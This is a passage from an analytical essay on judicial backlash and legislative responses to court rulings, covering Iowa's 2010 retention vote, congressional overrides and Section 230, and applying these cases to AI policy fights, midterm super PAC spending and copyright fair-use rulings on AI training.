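Bishin and colleagues used donations to examine whether what newspapers called a backlash was a public revolt or an organised campaign. They reasoned that a revolt should produce many small gifts from inside Iowa. They found six contributions totalling $990,851 (more than Pettys's figure, which counts reported spending), and only 1% of the money came from Iowa. Iowans were willing to give to politicians that year. The Republican candidate for governor had 13,995 donors, who gave an average of $630, and three-quarters of his money came from within the state.

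Bishin and colleagues also measured how many voters skipped the question on the justices. In 2002, about 40% of the people who voted for governor skipped the question on Michael Streit, one of the same justices. In 2010, only about 13% did. The drop was six or seven points larger for every additional ten percentage points in a county's share of evangelical church members, but it was not larger in counties where turnout had risen most. A survey that followed the same Iowans over time found no turn against same-sex marriage. Support was 26.8% before the ruling, 28.7% just after it and about 36% by March 2011.

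The survey is the best evidence that opinion did not drive the result. The other two tests are more ambiguous. A single cheque from a membership group can combine thousands of small gifts, and an angry voter could punish the justices without donating. Evangelicals who were furious without any group's prompting would also have turned over the ballot, so the county figures are better evidence of who took part than of who started the campaign. The timing is also less clear than Bishin and colleagues suggest. They stress that nobody publicly tied the ruling to the justices' election until August 2010, 16 months later, but Pettys reports that Vander Plaats had already called for the justices' removal during his primary campaign.

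Only about 27% of Iowans agreed with the ruling when the court issued it, so the campaign could focus on getting people who already disagreed to take part in a vote they usually skipped, without having to change many minds. Outside money paid for much of this effort, in Iowa and elsewhere. According to the Brennan Center, a policy institute that tracks judicial elections, votes on whether to keep judges accounted for 12% of spending on judicial elections in 2009–10, compared with 1% over the previous decade.

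Two years later, David Wiggins, a fourth justice from the same unanimous court, kept his seat with 54.5% of the vote. His opponents raised $466,127, and this time 68% came from within Iowa. He survived despite facing a more locally funded campaign than the other three justices had, which suggests that local money is a poor measure of popular anger. By then the ruling was three and a half years old, opinion had moved towards it, and a presidential election had brought out different voters.

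### Do courts hurt the causes they favour?

Iowa's experience suggests that winning in court ahead of public opinion can provoke a backlash, though scholars have debated since the early 1990s how widely this holds.

Gerald Rosenberg argues in *The Hollow Hope* that courts can achieve little alone because they depend on the rest of government for money and enforcement. His best-known evidence is what happened after *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the Supreme Court declared racial segregation in public schools unconstitutional. Ten years later, only about 1.2% of Black children in the eleven former Confederate states went to school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act and made federal school funding depend on compliance, and by 1968–69 the figure was about 32%. These numbers are strong evidence that enforcement mattered, but they don't settle whether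 Congress would have acted in 1964 without *Brown*.

Michael Klarman thinks that rulings can have large effects, including the opposite of what the winners wanted. He argues that *Brown* helped the most extreme segregationists win office in the South, and that their televised violence against protesters then turned northern opinion in favour of the Civil Rights Act. In *From the Closet to the Altar* (2013), he makes a similar argument about same-sex marriage. A court that moves ahead of the public forces an issue onto the agenda when opponents care about it more than supporters do. The year after Massachusetts's 2003 ruling for same-sex marriage, thirteen states adopted constitutional amendments against it. Some polling also supports him. Bishin and colleagues cite two studies that found lower support for legal homosexual relations after Supreme Court rulings on the subject.

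The order of events is weaker evidence than it looks, because organisers were at work before the Massachusetts ruling. Leaders of the Christian right met in June 2003, five months earlier, and formed a coalition to put marriage amendments on state ballots. Another coalition had formed in January 1996, and 41 states considered laws against same-sex marriage that year, when no state allowed it. Klarman's supporters can fairly reply that a Hawaii court had come close to legalising it in 1993. Activists may react to a ruling they expect as well as to one they have lost.

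Linda Greenhouse and Reva Siegel base their doubts about the usual story of *Roe* on records from before 1973. Catholic bishops were organising against abortion by the late 1960s. New York's legislature legalised abortion in 1970 and voted to repeal the law two years later, but the governor vetoed the repeal. Republican strategists saw a chance to win over Catholic Democrats, and President Nixon came out against abortion before the 1972 election. This is good evidence that *Roe* did not start the conflict, and that a legislature can provoke much the same reaction as a court. It is harder to tell from events before *Roe* whether the ruling made the conflict worse.

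Thomas Keck's *Beyond Backlash* (2009) tracked gay rights afterwards across court rulings, statutes and referendums, and found little evidence of a consistent backlash. Several gains followed the 2004 state amendments banning same-sex marriage: between 2005 and 2007, Connecticut, New Jersey, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington created civil unions or domestic partnerships, and Massachusetts legislators refused to send voters an amendment reversing their court's decision. Keck's tally is good evidence against the claim that the lawsuits set the movement back as a whole. It is less informative about the states that adopted bans, where many couples had to wait for *Obergefell* in 2015 to marry.

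A lawsuit can also be useful to people who lose it. Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994) studies campaigns for pay equity, the principle that jobs done mostly by women should pay as much as comparable jobs done mostly by men. Courts largely came to reject the legal argument, but unions used the suits to publicise the pay gap, recruit members and put pressure on employers. Washington State's employees won at trial in 1983 and lost on appeal in 1985, but the state still agreed to a settlement that raised their pay. McCann drew heavily on interviews with activists, which are good evidence of what the suits meant to them but weaker evidence of how the unions would have done without suing.

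Nobody has a reliable estimate of a ruling's net effect, since no state can be observed both with and without the ruling. There is better evidence that in the marriage and abortion cases, the ruling gave a movement that already existed a target and a reason to ask for money.

### What a campaign needs, and who has it in AI

The Iowa campaign had an existing network, money, a loss it could make vivid to voters, a route around the court and a convenient date. Most people who lose a lawsuit lack several of these. The groups with the most at stake in AI rulings differ widely in how many of these advantages they have and how strong those advantages are.

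| Group | Ruling that would hurt it | What it already has | Main routes outside court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators' unions and guilds | AI training on their work is lawful | Members, contracts, the ability to strike | Bargaining, Congress |
| Publishers | AI training on their work is lawful | Money, lawyers, an audience | Licensing deals, Congress |
| Parents' groups | Free speech protects what chatbots write | Sympathetic victims, little money | State legislatures, attorneys general |
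| State attorneys general | A state AI law is unconstitutional | Staff, public office | New suits, their own elections |
| Industry political committees | Training on copyrighted work is unlawful | Very large donors | Congress, federal and state elections |
| Safety groups | Disclosure laws violate free speech | One wealthy corporate backer, few members | State legislatures, Congress |

Creators and publishers have the organisation for a political fight, but they also have alternatives. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won contract terms on it. A publisher can sell its archive to an AI company, which would leave it less reason to spend money campaigning for stricter law. A defeat in court would weaken both groups' bargaining position, so it might push them towards Congress. But they would probably struggle to make their loss vivid to people who do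 not write or perform for a living.

A family that has lost a child, like the one in *Garcia*, is easier to sympathise with than a publisher, but has no fund for a political campaign. State attorneys general can provide some of the missing resources. They have lawyers and investigators, and in the 43 states that elect them, they can win votes by taking up a popular complaint against an AI company.

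An AI company that lost a liability case would be a less sympathetic victim. In a rough parallel from Illinois in 2010, opponents gave $636,210 to remove Justice Thomas Kilbride in a campaign over tort reform (limits on what injured people can win in court). That was nearly twice what opponents in Iowa raised per justice, but Kilbride kept his seat with 65.9% of the vote. One case proves little, but it fits the idea that campaign money works better when it appeals to feelings voters already have.

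Voters can remove the judges, as Iowans did, only after some state court rulings. California, where several of the biggest AI companies have their headquarters, also lets voters remove its supreme court justices, and in 1986 they removed three, mainly over the death penalty. After other rulings, the losing side has to work through legislators or ballot measures.

Timing matters for these routes. Iowans voted 19 months after *Varnum*, while the issue was still fresh. If an appeals court ruled on AI training early in 2027, the next congressional elections would be more than a year and a half away, in November 2028. If opinion settles within about two years, as the long-run studies suggest, someone would have to sustain the anger until then.

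A ruling on AI could also divide people who agree on safety. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is the main funder of the largest pro-safety political network, and authors have sued the company over its training data. A court defeat for AI companies would please many creators who want stricter regulation but hurt the company that funds much of the campaign for it.

### The money in the 2026 midterms

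AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political committees and non-profits before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The AI super PACs copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that spent tens of millions in 2024 to reward friendly politicians and punish critics. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by election day.

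Most of that came from two opposed networks. The figures below are from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, two pages of a tracker that White runs.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one federal rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and some of its staff |
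| Spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest single effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither side can claim a clear victory for its policy. Nationally, AI committees spent $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans, but the comparison is misleading because much of the Democratic figure went on this primary.

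After the primaries, the committees pulled back. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race, about $5 million, supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Her opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

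Committees can raise their success rates by backing candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92%, won all 74 races in which its candidates were the favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Still, safe winners may feel grateful for the support, and legislators may fear a well-funded committee even if it never attacks them. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker and so a weaker source, lists two idle state-level committees backed by Meta, with $45 million and $20 million.

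By Bishin's donor test, Leading the Future is strongly elite-led, since Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million of the $80.8 million it raised. Yet it achieved less in contested races than the Iowa campaign did with under $1 million. The Iowa organisers had a majority on their side and mobilised it for an obscure vote, while the AI industry was spending against public feeling in races that people were watching. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September poll in which more than 75% of Americans had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. On data centres, voters seem to have been ahead of the organised groups.

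There is no sign that a court ruling set off this spending, or that any 2026 campaign used one the way Vander Plaats used *Varnum*. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, two months after the first federal rulings on training generative AI, which largely favoured the companies. But its declared target was state legislation, and it started weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. Public First formed to oppose Leading the Future. Smaller examples may exist, because trackers of federal spending would miss a candidate for state office who attacked a judge's decision about chatbots.

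Lawsuits are easier to find during campaign season than rulings. The eight attorneys general announced their suits against OpenAI a few weeks before the midterms. Like McCann's unions, they did not need a ruling to draw attention to their complaint.

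## How legislatures answer court rulings

Iowa's voters removed three judges, but same-sex couples in the state continued to marry, because the campaign never won the constitutional amendment it had originally sought. Changing the law usually takes a legislature, and legislatures quite often do nothing about a ruling. Their strongest response is to override it. If the court has struck down a law, legislators can instead redraft it to meet the judges' objection. They can also pass a reform that sounds like a reversal but changes little, or threaten the court's powers.

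### How often Congress overrides the Supreme Court

Congress leaves most Supreme Court rulings alone. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, by Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford, examined the 5,484 decisions that the Court issued between 1946 and 1990. Congress overrode 197 of them, or 3.6%, in that time.

Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, counted 286 overrides of 275 decisions. There were 68 in the 1970s, 75 in the 1980s, 104 in the 1990s and 28 in the 2000s. Hasen (2013), in *End of the Dialogue?*, puts the decline earlier. By his count, Congress overrode an average of 12 decisions in each two-year term from 1975 to 1990, 5.8 in the 1990s and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012.

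The two counts differ over the 1990s because the researchers searched differently. Hasen looked for discussions of Supreme Court decisions in committee reports, which explain a bill to the rest of Congress. Christiansen and Eskridge also used a legal database that flags decisions a later statute has displaced. In *Conscious Congressional Overriding of the Supreme Court, Gridlock, and Partisan Politics*, Hasen and a co-author objected that this wider search also catches statutes that changed a ruling's effect by accident. Their count of deliberate overrides is the better guide to backlash. It adds 25 overrides to Hasen's list and still shows a steep decline, which continued through 2014.

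Hasen blames polarisation for the decline in overrides. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so an override that only one party wants has little chance unless that party holds the presidency and large majorities in Congress. Democrats did in 2009, and they reversed a 2007 decision that had made it harder to sue over unequal pay. Christiansen and Eskridge reply that Congress was already polarising in the 1990s, when overrides peaked. They think Congress later turned to terrorism, taxes and health care, where court rulings matter less, and they expected overrides to recover.

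They also proposed a test based on *Vance v. Ball State University*, a 2013 decision in which the Court narrowed protection against harassment at work. If Congress didn't override it by the end of the decade, they wrote, that would support the view that the downturn was a long-term trend. Congress didn't override it, which supports Hasen's view of how long the decline would last but doesn't settle the cause. Congress still passes some bipartisan overrides. In 2022 it let people take sexual harassment claims to court even if they had signed contracts requiring private arbitration, which earlier rulings had enforced.

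Congress seldom acts, and Christiansen and Eskridge expected federal agencies to fill some of the gap by reinterpreting statutes themselves, because judges at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so an agency that loses in court now depends more on Congress.

### What makes an override more likely

Uribe and colleagues explain why overrides are rare by placing the members of Congress and the president on a line from left to right. Some of them can block a bill, such as the senator whose vote would be the sixtieth. If a ruling falls between the leftmost and the rightmost of these people, any change makes one of them worse off, and that person blocks it. Only rulings outside that range are at risk of being overridden, and the risk should grow with their distance from it. Their data fit this prediction. The model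 also suggests that polarisation makes overrides rarer, because the range widens as the parties move apart.

Christiansen and Eskridge compared the decisions that Congress overrode with the Court's decisions more generally.

| | Decisions generally | Overridden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 35% | 28% |
| Narrowly divided | 40% | 49% |
| Federal government's side won | Almost 70% | About half |

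These shares imply that a narrowly divided decision is about 1.4 times as likely as any other to be overridden, and that a decision against the federal government is more than twice as likely to be overridden as one in its favour. Federal agencies help to write override bills and lobby for them, which probably explains much of the second figure. Overrides are also more common when a justice explicitly invites one. The number of briefs from outside groups makes no detectable difference, so a large number of them in an AI case is a poor predictor of what Congress will do. Christiansen and Eskridge present all of these as correlations, and doubling a chance of around 4% raises it only to about 8%.

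*Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) had several of these features. A nuclear worker's family had won punitive damages under state law, and the government argued that federal regulation of nuclear power barred the award. The Court ruled for the family 5–4, and Congress overrode the decision in 1988. An AI company that lost a large state verdict could make a similar argument if Congress had already created a federal regulatory system for AI.

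Most overrides involve little anger. Christiansen and Eskridge classify about two-thirds as routine updates, often with support from both parties, and about a fifth as rebukes that restore what Congress says it originally meant. The rebukes came an average of 3.5 years after the ruling, compared with 13 years for the rest. The best-known rebuke is the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which reversed 12 decisions on job discrimination. President George H. W. Bush had vetoed a similar bill in 1990, but the 1991 act passed the Senate by 93 to 5 and the House by 381 to 38.

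Congress has sometimes taken years to respond to rulings that limit safety regulators. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration had no authority over tobacco, and Congress did not grant that authority until 2009.

### Section 230, the closest technology precedent

None of these counts includes the override most relevant to AI, because it reversed a state trial judge. In 1994 an anonymous user of a message board run by Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. In May 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy was liable for the post, as a newspaper is for a letter it prints, because it used staff and software to remove offensive messages. A federal judge had already cleared CompuServe, a rival that did not screen posts. Under the two rulings, a service could avoid liability by leaving everything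 up.

Representatives Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote a bill to reverse *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. The House adopted it by 420 to 4 in August 1995. It became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, part of a telecommunications law that President Clinton signed in February 1996, less than nine months after the ruling. The report accompanying the final bill named the case as one Congress meant to overrule.

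Several things made the ruling easy to override. It rested on common law, so an ordinary statute could replace it. It hurt a growing industry immediately and embarrassed politicians who wanted online services to remove more indecent material. The people who stood to lose from the change were future victims of defamation, who had not organised because most of them did not yet know they would be victims. Congress could also attach the change to a bill that was already on its way to passage.

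Section 230 has lasted for three decades, partly because judges read it broadly. A federal appeals court held in 1997 that the law protects a service even after someone has reported a defamatory post. Congress has narrowed it significantly only once, in 2018, for sex trafficking. The law shielded companies and displaced conflicting state law without imposing any significant safety duties in return. An AI company that lost in a state court might reasonably ask for the same protection, but it would face opposition from parents' groups and state attorneys general, which Prodigy did not.

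Overrides do not always hold this well. *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides* reports that courts often keep relying on precedents that Congress has overridden. The justices can also revisit the subject on constitutional grounds. Congress strengthened the Voting Rights Act in 1982 and 2006 in response to decisions it thought too narrow, but in 2013 the Court disabled the requirement that some states get federal approval before changing their voting rules. Roll Call reports that a 2026 decision further limited the act by restricting the creation of districts where minority voters form a majority.

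### Redrafting the law after *Furman*

In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court set aside death sentences by five votes to four, sparing more than 600 prisoners from execution. The five justices in the majority each wrote their own opinion. Two thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional. The other three objected to how states used it, mainly because juries had almost no guidance in choosing who died, so the results looked random.

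That left room for new laws. Florida passed one within six months, and 35 states eventually did so in all, following two main designs. Some states made death mandatory for certain crimes, which removed the jury's choice. Others kept the choice but structured it, with a separate hearing on the sentence and a list of circumstances that could justify execution. In *Gregg v. Georgia* and four companion cases in 1976, the Court upheld the structured laws of Georgia, Florida and Texas and rejected the mandatory laws of North Carolina and Louisiana. Executions resumed in 1977, and states have since carried out more than 1,600.

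Public opinion helped. Support for the death penalty in Gallup's polls rose from 50% a few months before *Furman* to 57% a few months after, though it had been rising since 1966, so the ruling may only have sped up the change. But legislators did more than react in anger. They also tried to work out what three particular justices would accept, and the states that guessed wrong had to start again.

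Researchers have tried to measure how common such responses are, with widely varying results. Blackstone, whose work Uribe and colleagues summarise, found 111 bills responding to 43 constitutional decisions between 1995 and 2010, of which 18 became law. An earlier study they cite found that Congress responded with a statute to 41 of 569 rulings that struck down a law, or 7%. Emenaker, in *Constitutional Interpretation and Congressional Overrides*, examined only rulings against federal laws. Under Chief Justice Rehnquist, who led the Court from 1986 to 2005, there were 41 of these, and Congress overrode 12, or 29%, according to Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?*

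Emenaker concludes that constitutional rulings may be easier to override than statutory ones, but the comparison is misleading. When the Court strikes down a federal law, a majority of Congress has already voted for the policy at least once and may only need to find another way to enact it. Most rulings that interpret a statute do not go against such a majority. The same reasoning suggests that a state is likely to try again after a court strikes down its AI law, provided the judges objected to how the law worked and not to its purpose.

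### *Kelo* and the reform that changes little

In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a Connecticut city could take private homes, with compensation, for a redevelopment project it hoped would bring jobs and tax revenue. In polls, more than 80% of Americans disapproved, and people on the left and the right were equally angry. The majority wrote that states were free to set stricter limits.

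In response, the House passed a bill by 376 to 38 to withhold federal development money from places that took property this way, but the Senate never voted on it. Some 45 states changed their laws. The law professor Ilya Somin, who has studied these reforms, judges that more than half of those written by legislatures did little or nothing. Typically, a state banned taking property for economic development but still allowed it for "blight", which the law defined so loosely that almost any neighbourhood could qualify, but Florida banned takings for blight as well. Measures that citizens put on the ballot tended to be stronger than those that came from legislators.

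Somin is a critic of *Kelo* who wants tight limits on taking property, so he sets a high bar for an effective reform. A legislature that kept an exception for blight may sincerely have wanted it. Still, his explanation that the laws were weak because few voters knew what they did is persuasive. In a 2007 survey he draws on, only 13% of people knew both whether their state had passed a reform and whether it was likely to work. Developers and city governments followed the details closely. Legislators could therefore satisfy angry voters by passing a law called a reform, while defining blight broadly enough to satisfy developers.

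In New London the promised development never came, and the land stood empty for years.

Few voters could judge how much an AI bill would change. For example, a state might require chatbots to be safe for children but exempt any product that carries a warning label. Researchers who count laws as evidence of backlash would then record a strong reaction even though little had changed.

### *Citizens United* and the reform that never came

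Americans disliked *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) about as much as they disliked *Kelo*. The Court held 5–4 that the First Amendment protects independent election spending by corporations and unions. A Washington Post and ABC News poll soon afterwards found 80% opposed to the ruling, including large majorities of both parties.

States could respond to *Kelo* by limiting their own use of eminent domain, but *Citizens United* prevented them from restricting companies' political spending. Montana's highest court upheld a state ban on such spending that was about a century old, and the US Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2012 without hearing argument. Legislators could undo the main holding of *Citizens United* only through a constitutional amendment. A proposed amendment received 54 votes to 42 in the Senate in 2014, far short of the two-thirds it needed. More than twenty states have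 called for an amendment.

The justices had left Congress one substantial option by voting eight to one to uphold rules that make political spenders disclose who they are. The House passed a bill to strengthen those rules in June 2010. In September it got 59 votes in the Senate, one fewer than it needed, and no Republican voted for it. Republican voters disliked the ruling, but their senators did not think a disclosure law was in the party's interest. The bill's defeat suggests that constitutional limits only partly explain why Congress failed to answer the ruling.

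Outside groups spent about $340 million on federal elections in 2008 and about $4.5 billion in 2024. *Citizens United* and a later lower-court decision created the super PACs that AI companies and investors used in the 2026 midterms. The ruling thus gave its beneficiaries a new way to influence the legislators who might have limited it.

### Threats to the court

Members of Congress can also try to limit judges' powers through what political scientists call court-curbing bills. These might set a retirement age for justices, bar federal courts from hearing a class of cases or let Congress cancel a decision. After the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, Senator Ted Cruz proposed retention votes for justices, like those in Iowa. Such bills almost never pass, so justices might be expected to ignore them.

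Clark argues in *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy* that the justices pay attention to bills that would curb the Court because these bills are a sign of public opinion. Other officials may stop carrying out the decisions of a Court that has lost public support. Members of Congress are closer to voters, so a wave of hostile bills suggests that support is slipping. One of three justices Clark interviewed said that when public interest is high "we have to be careful not to reach too far."

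The theory predicts that justices should take criticism more seriously when it comes from members who generally like the Court's rulings. Members who dislike the rulings have a reason to attack the Court whatever the public thinks. Members who like them lose something when the Court becomes timid, so their criticism is more believable. If the justices instead feared that the bills would pass, they should worry most about their opponents.

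Clark collected every court-curbing bill from 1877 to 2006 and found that the more bills were introduced in a year, the fewer federal laws the Court struck down the next. The Court struck down 284 federal laws over the period, and Clark estimates that it would have struck down another 143 if Congress had introduced no such bills. The effect was clear when the same party dominated Congress and the Court and statistically insignificant when opposing parties did, as the theory predicts.

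The estimate depends on the model because hostile bills are not introduced at random. Something that angered Congress could also have made the justices cautious. A common cause like this would explain the total of 143 more easily than the party comparison.

Later research supports a narrower version of the claim. *Judicial Guardians* (Hager and Uribe-McGuire 2024) reviews a 2011 study that found a consistent effect only when the justices had most reason to worry about their standing. Another study found that the response came mainly from the chief justice and the swing justice, whose vote decides close cases. Hager and Uribe-McGuire's own study of how the Supreme Court handled federal cases from 1953 to 2008 found that after an increase in court-curbing bills, the justices were more likely to reverse lower courts that had struck down a federal law.

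They illustrate this with a 2002 appeals court ruling that the words "under God" in the Pledge of Allegiance violated the Constitution. Members of Congress introduced seven bills that criticised the decision or urged the Supreme Court to overturn it, and four more that would have stopped federal courts from hearing such cases. In 2004 the Court disposed of the case, finding that the father who had sued had no legal right to bring it.

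These studies cover federal laws, but most of the AI laws now in court come from states. A justice who hesitates to offend Congress has no obvious reason to uphold a statute from California or Minnesota, especially if many members of Congress oppose it. Bills hostile to the courts might even make judges more likely to strike down state laws, if the bills come from members who think the courts have been too lenient towards state regulation.

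### Predicting the response to AI rulings

*Furman*, *Kelo*, *Prodigy* and *Citizens United* suggest some conditions that may help predict how legislatures will respond to a ruling. These cases cannot confirm the conditions, because they are famous and were chosen with their outcomes already known. Rulings on AI can provide a fairer test if the predictions are made before legislatures respond.

Legislatures are most likely to answer a ruling quickly and lastingly when an ordinary statute is enough, the ruling immediately hurts an organised group, and nobody with comparable influence defends it. A bill that is already moving makes this likelier still. Suppose a state's highest court held an AI company liable for whatever its chatbot wrote. The company would be in Prodigy's position, except that organised groups would oppose a liability shield. If this account is right, we should not expect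 Congress to pass a simple shield within three years, though it might pass one that also gives opponents something, such as safety duties. If a simple shield did pass that quickly, the account would be wrong about how much organised opponents matter.

Legislatures will probably pass token reforms when a ruling angers many people who will not read the new law and an organised group benefits from the old rule. Researchers can test this prediction by having people with no stake in the issue judge whether each new statute would have changed the result in the case that provoked it. Citizen-written ballot measures should pass this test more often than bills from legislators.

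If a court finds a law unconstitutional because of its wording or breadth, legislatures will probably redraft it. States can act separately, so the first new versions should appear within about a year. If the judges rejected the law's purpose, or if the only remaining remedy divides the political parties, legislatures will most likely not respond, however unpopular the ruling. When a court strikes down a disclosure requirement in an AI safety law, the legislative response may therefore depend largely on whether the court also describes a requirement it would accept.

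## Copyright rulings on AI training

Congress wrote the fair-use defence into the Copyright Act in 1976 and can rewrite it by ordinary statute, so copyright is a useful area for studying how politics responds to AI rulings. One prediction is that companies will pay copyright owners through settlements and licences until few people still want to fight. A competing prediction is that a ruling will cost developers so much that Congress rescues them, as it rescued online services after the Prodigy judgment. By December 2026 companies had paid a great deal and Congress had done very little, but no court had yet dealt a large developer a defeat costly enough to test the second prediction.

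### What the judges decided

The Act tells judges to weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market or value. There is no formula, though purpose and market effect usually matter most. Judges assess purpose by asking whether the use is transformative, meaning that it does something new instead of standing in for the original. They assess market effect by considering lost sales and markets that the owner could reasonably be expected to enter. Disputes about AI are mostly over what training is for and which lost income counts.

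In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued over the books used to train the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. It later bought print books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup in San Francisco held that training was fair use because it taught the model to write new text, and the authors did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their work. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use because it only changed their format. Downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not, even if Anthropic later trained on some of them.

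The authors also argued that Claude would flood the market with rival books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another San Francisco judge, Vince Chhabria, rejected that comparison because a schoolchild cannot produce countless competing works in a few hours. Under his theory, known as market dilution, a model can harm authors by producing huge numbers of romance novels or news articles, even if none of them copies a particular book. He thought this would make training without permission illegal in many cases. Meta still won because the thirteen authors had barely raised the argument and offered no real evidence for it. They had relied instead on lost licence fees and on the chance that Meta's model would reproduce their books, although their own expert could not get it to repeat more than about fifty words.

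Dilution has some support in the statute, which refers to the effect of the use on a work's "potential market" without saying how the harm must come about. But copyright has not usually protected authors from competition by new books in the same genre. Causation is also a problem, because a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright novels could flood the market just as well. An author would have to show that copying his or her books made the flood worse. Chhabria's partly practical answer is that a company that wants to build such a model should pay for what it uses. It is still unclear whether an author can prove the harm with sales figures.

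The third ruling, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, concerned a much smaller product. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court decision. ROSS Intelligence wanted to let lawyers ask questions in plain language and get relevant passages from published decisions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and several passages graded from great to irrelevant. They based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the passage they marked as great was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

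Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters in February 2025, partly revising an opinion he had written in the same case in 2023. He thought harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough to show a market effect, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) expected other judges to follow that reasoning. The Third Circuit affirmed his decision on 29 September 2026, becoming the first federal appeals court to decide whether training AI on copyrighted material was fair use.

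ROSS argued that its copying was only a step in training its AI, since customers never saw the headnotes. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves accepted that this made the use slightly different but focused on the finished product's purpose. Both Westlaw and ROSS used headnotes to help people find law. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the use was "minimally transformative at best."

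*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the fullest account of the remaining factors. The headnotes were published and largely factual, which slightly favoured ROSS. ROSS also said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, which would be about 22,000, far more than the 2,243 the ruling covers. The judges instead asked whether ROSS had needed to take any. Its contractors could have written the questions from the roughly ten million copyright-free court decisions ROSS already had, but they used headnotes because it was easier. It also didn't help ROSS that its staff had tried to get into Westlaw by using other people's accounts and hiding who they worked for.

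| Factor | *Bartz*, on training | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours Anthropic | Favours Meta | Favours Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Favours the authors | Favours the authors | Slightly favours ROSS |
| Amount taken | Favours Anthropic | Favours Meta | Favours Thomson Reuters |
| Market effect | Favours Anthropic | Favours Meta, for lack of evidence | Favours Thomson Reuters |

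### How far the ROSS ruling reaches

The Third Circuit described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it only returned passages from existing decisions. Chatbot makers can therefore argue that the ruling does not apply to them, since a general-purpose model does not do the same job as a novel and they have no free substitute for modern books comparable to ROSS's ten million court decisions. A few months earlier, in April 2026, the same court held that UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes, was probably making fair use of copyrighted standards that governments had written into law. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the deciding factor in that case was the standards body's failure to prove that the site was taking its market. Thomson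 Reuters had better evidence of harm.

Parts of the reasoning still apply to generative AI. If judges focus on the product rather than the training, the important question is whether the product competes with the material used to train it. A chatbot that answers questions about yesterday's news does something close to what a newspaper does. One that helps people write emails doesn't compete with the novels it learned from, though it might if many customers used it to write fiction. So the ruling should worry OpenAI more in its dispute with the *New York Times* than in its disputes with novelists.

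Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count the fees that authors might have earned by selling their books as training data. They thought the argument was circular, because a company owes a fee only if the use is unfair. The Third Circuit, however, found that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly ..." (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). Thomson Reuters had not sold such licences to others, but it had trained its own search tools on the headnotes, and the court thought that this was enough to show a market. (Mills's article wrongly says that the Third Circuit also affirmed *Bartz*, which no appeals court reviewed.) If other courts agree with the Third Circuit, each new licensing deal will be evidence against the companies that haven't signed one.

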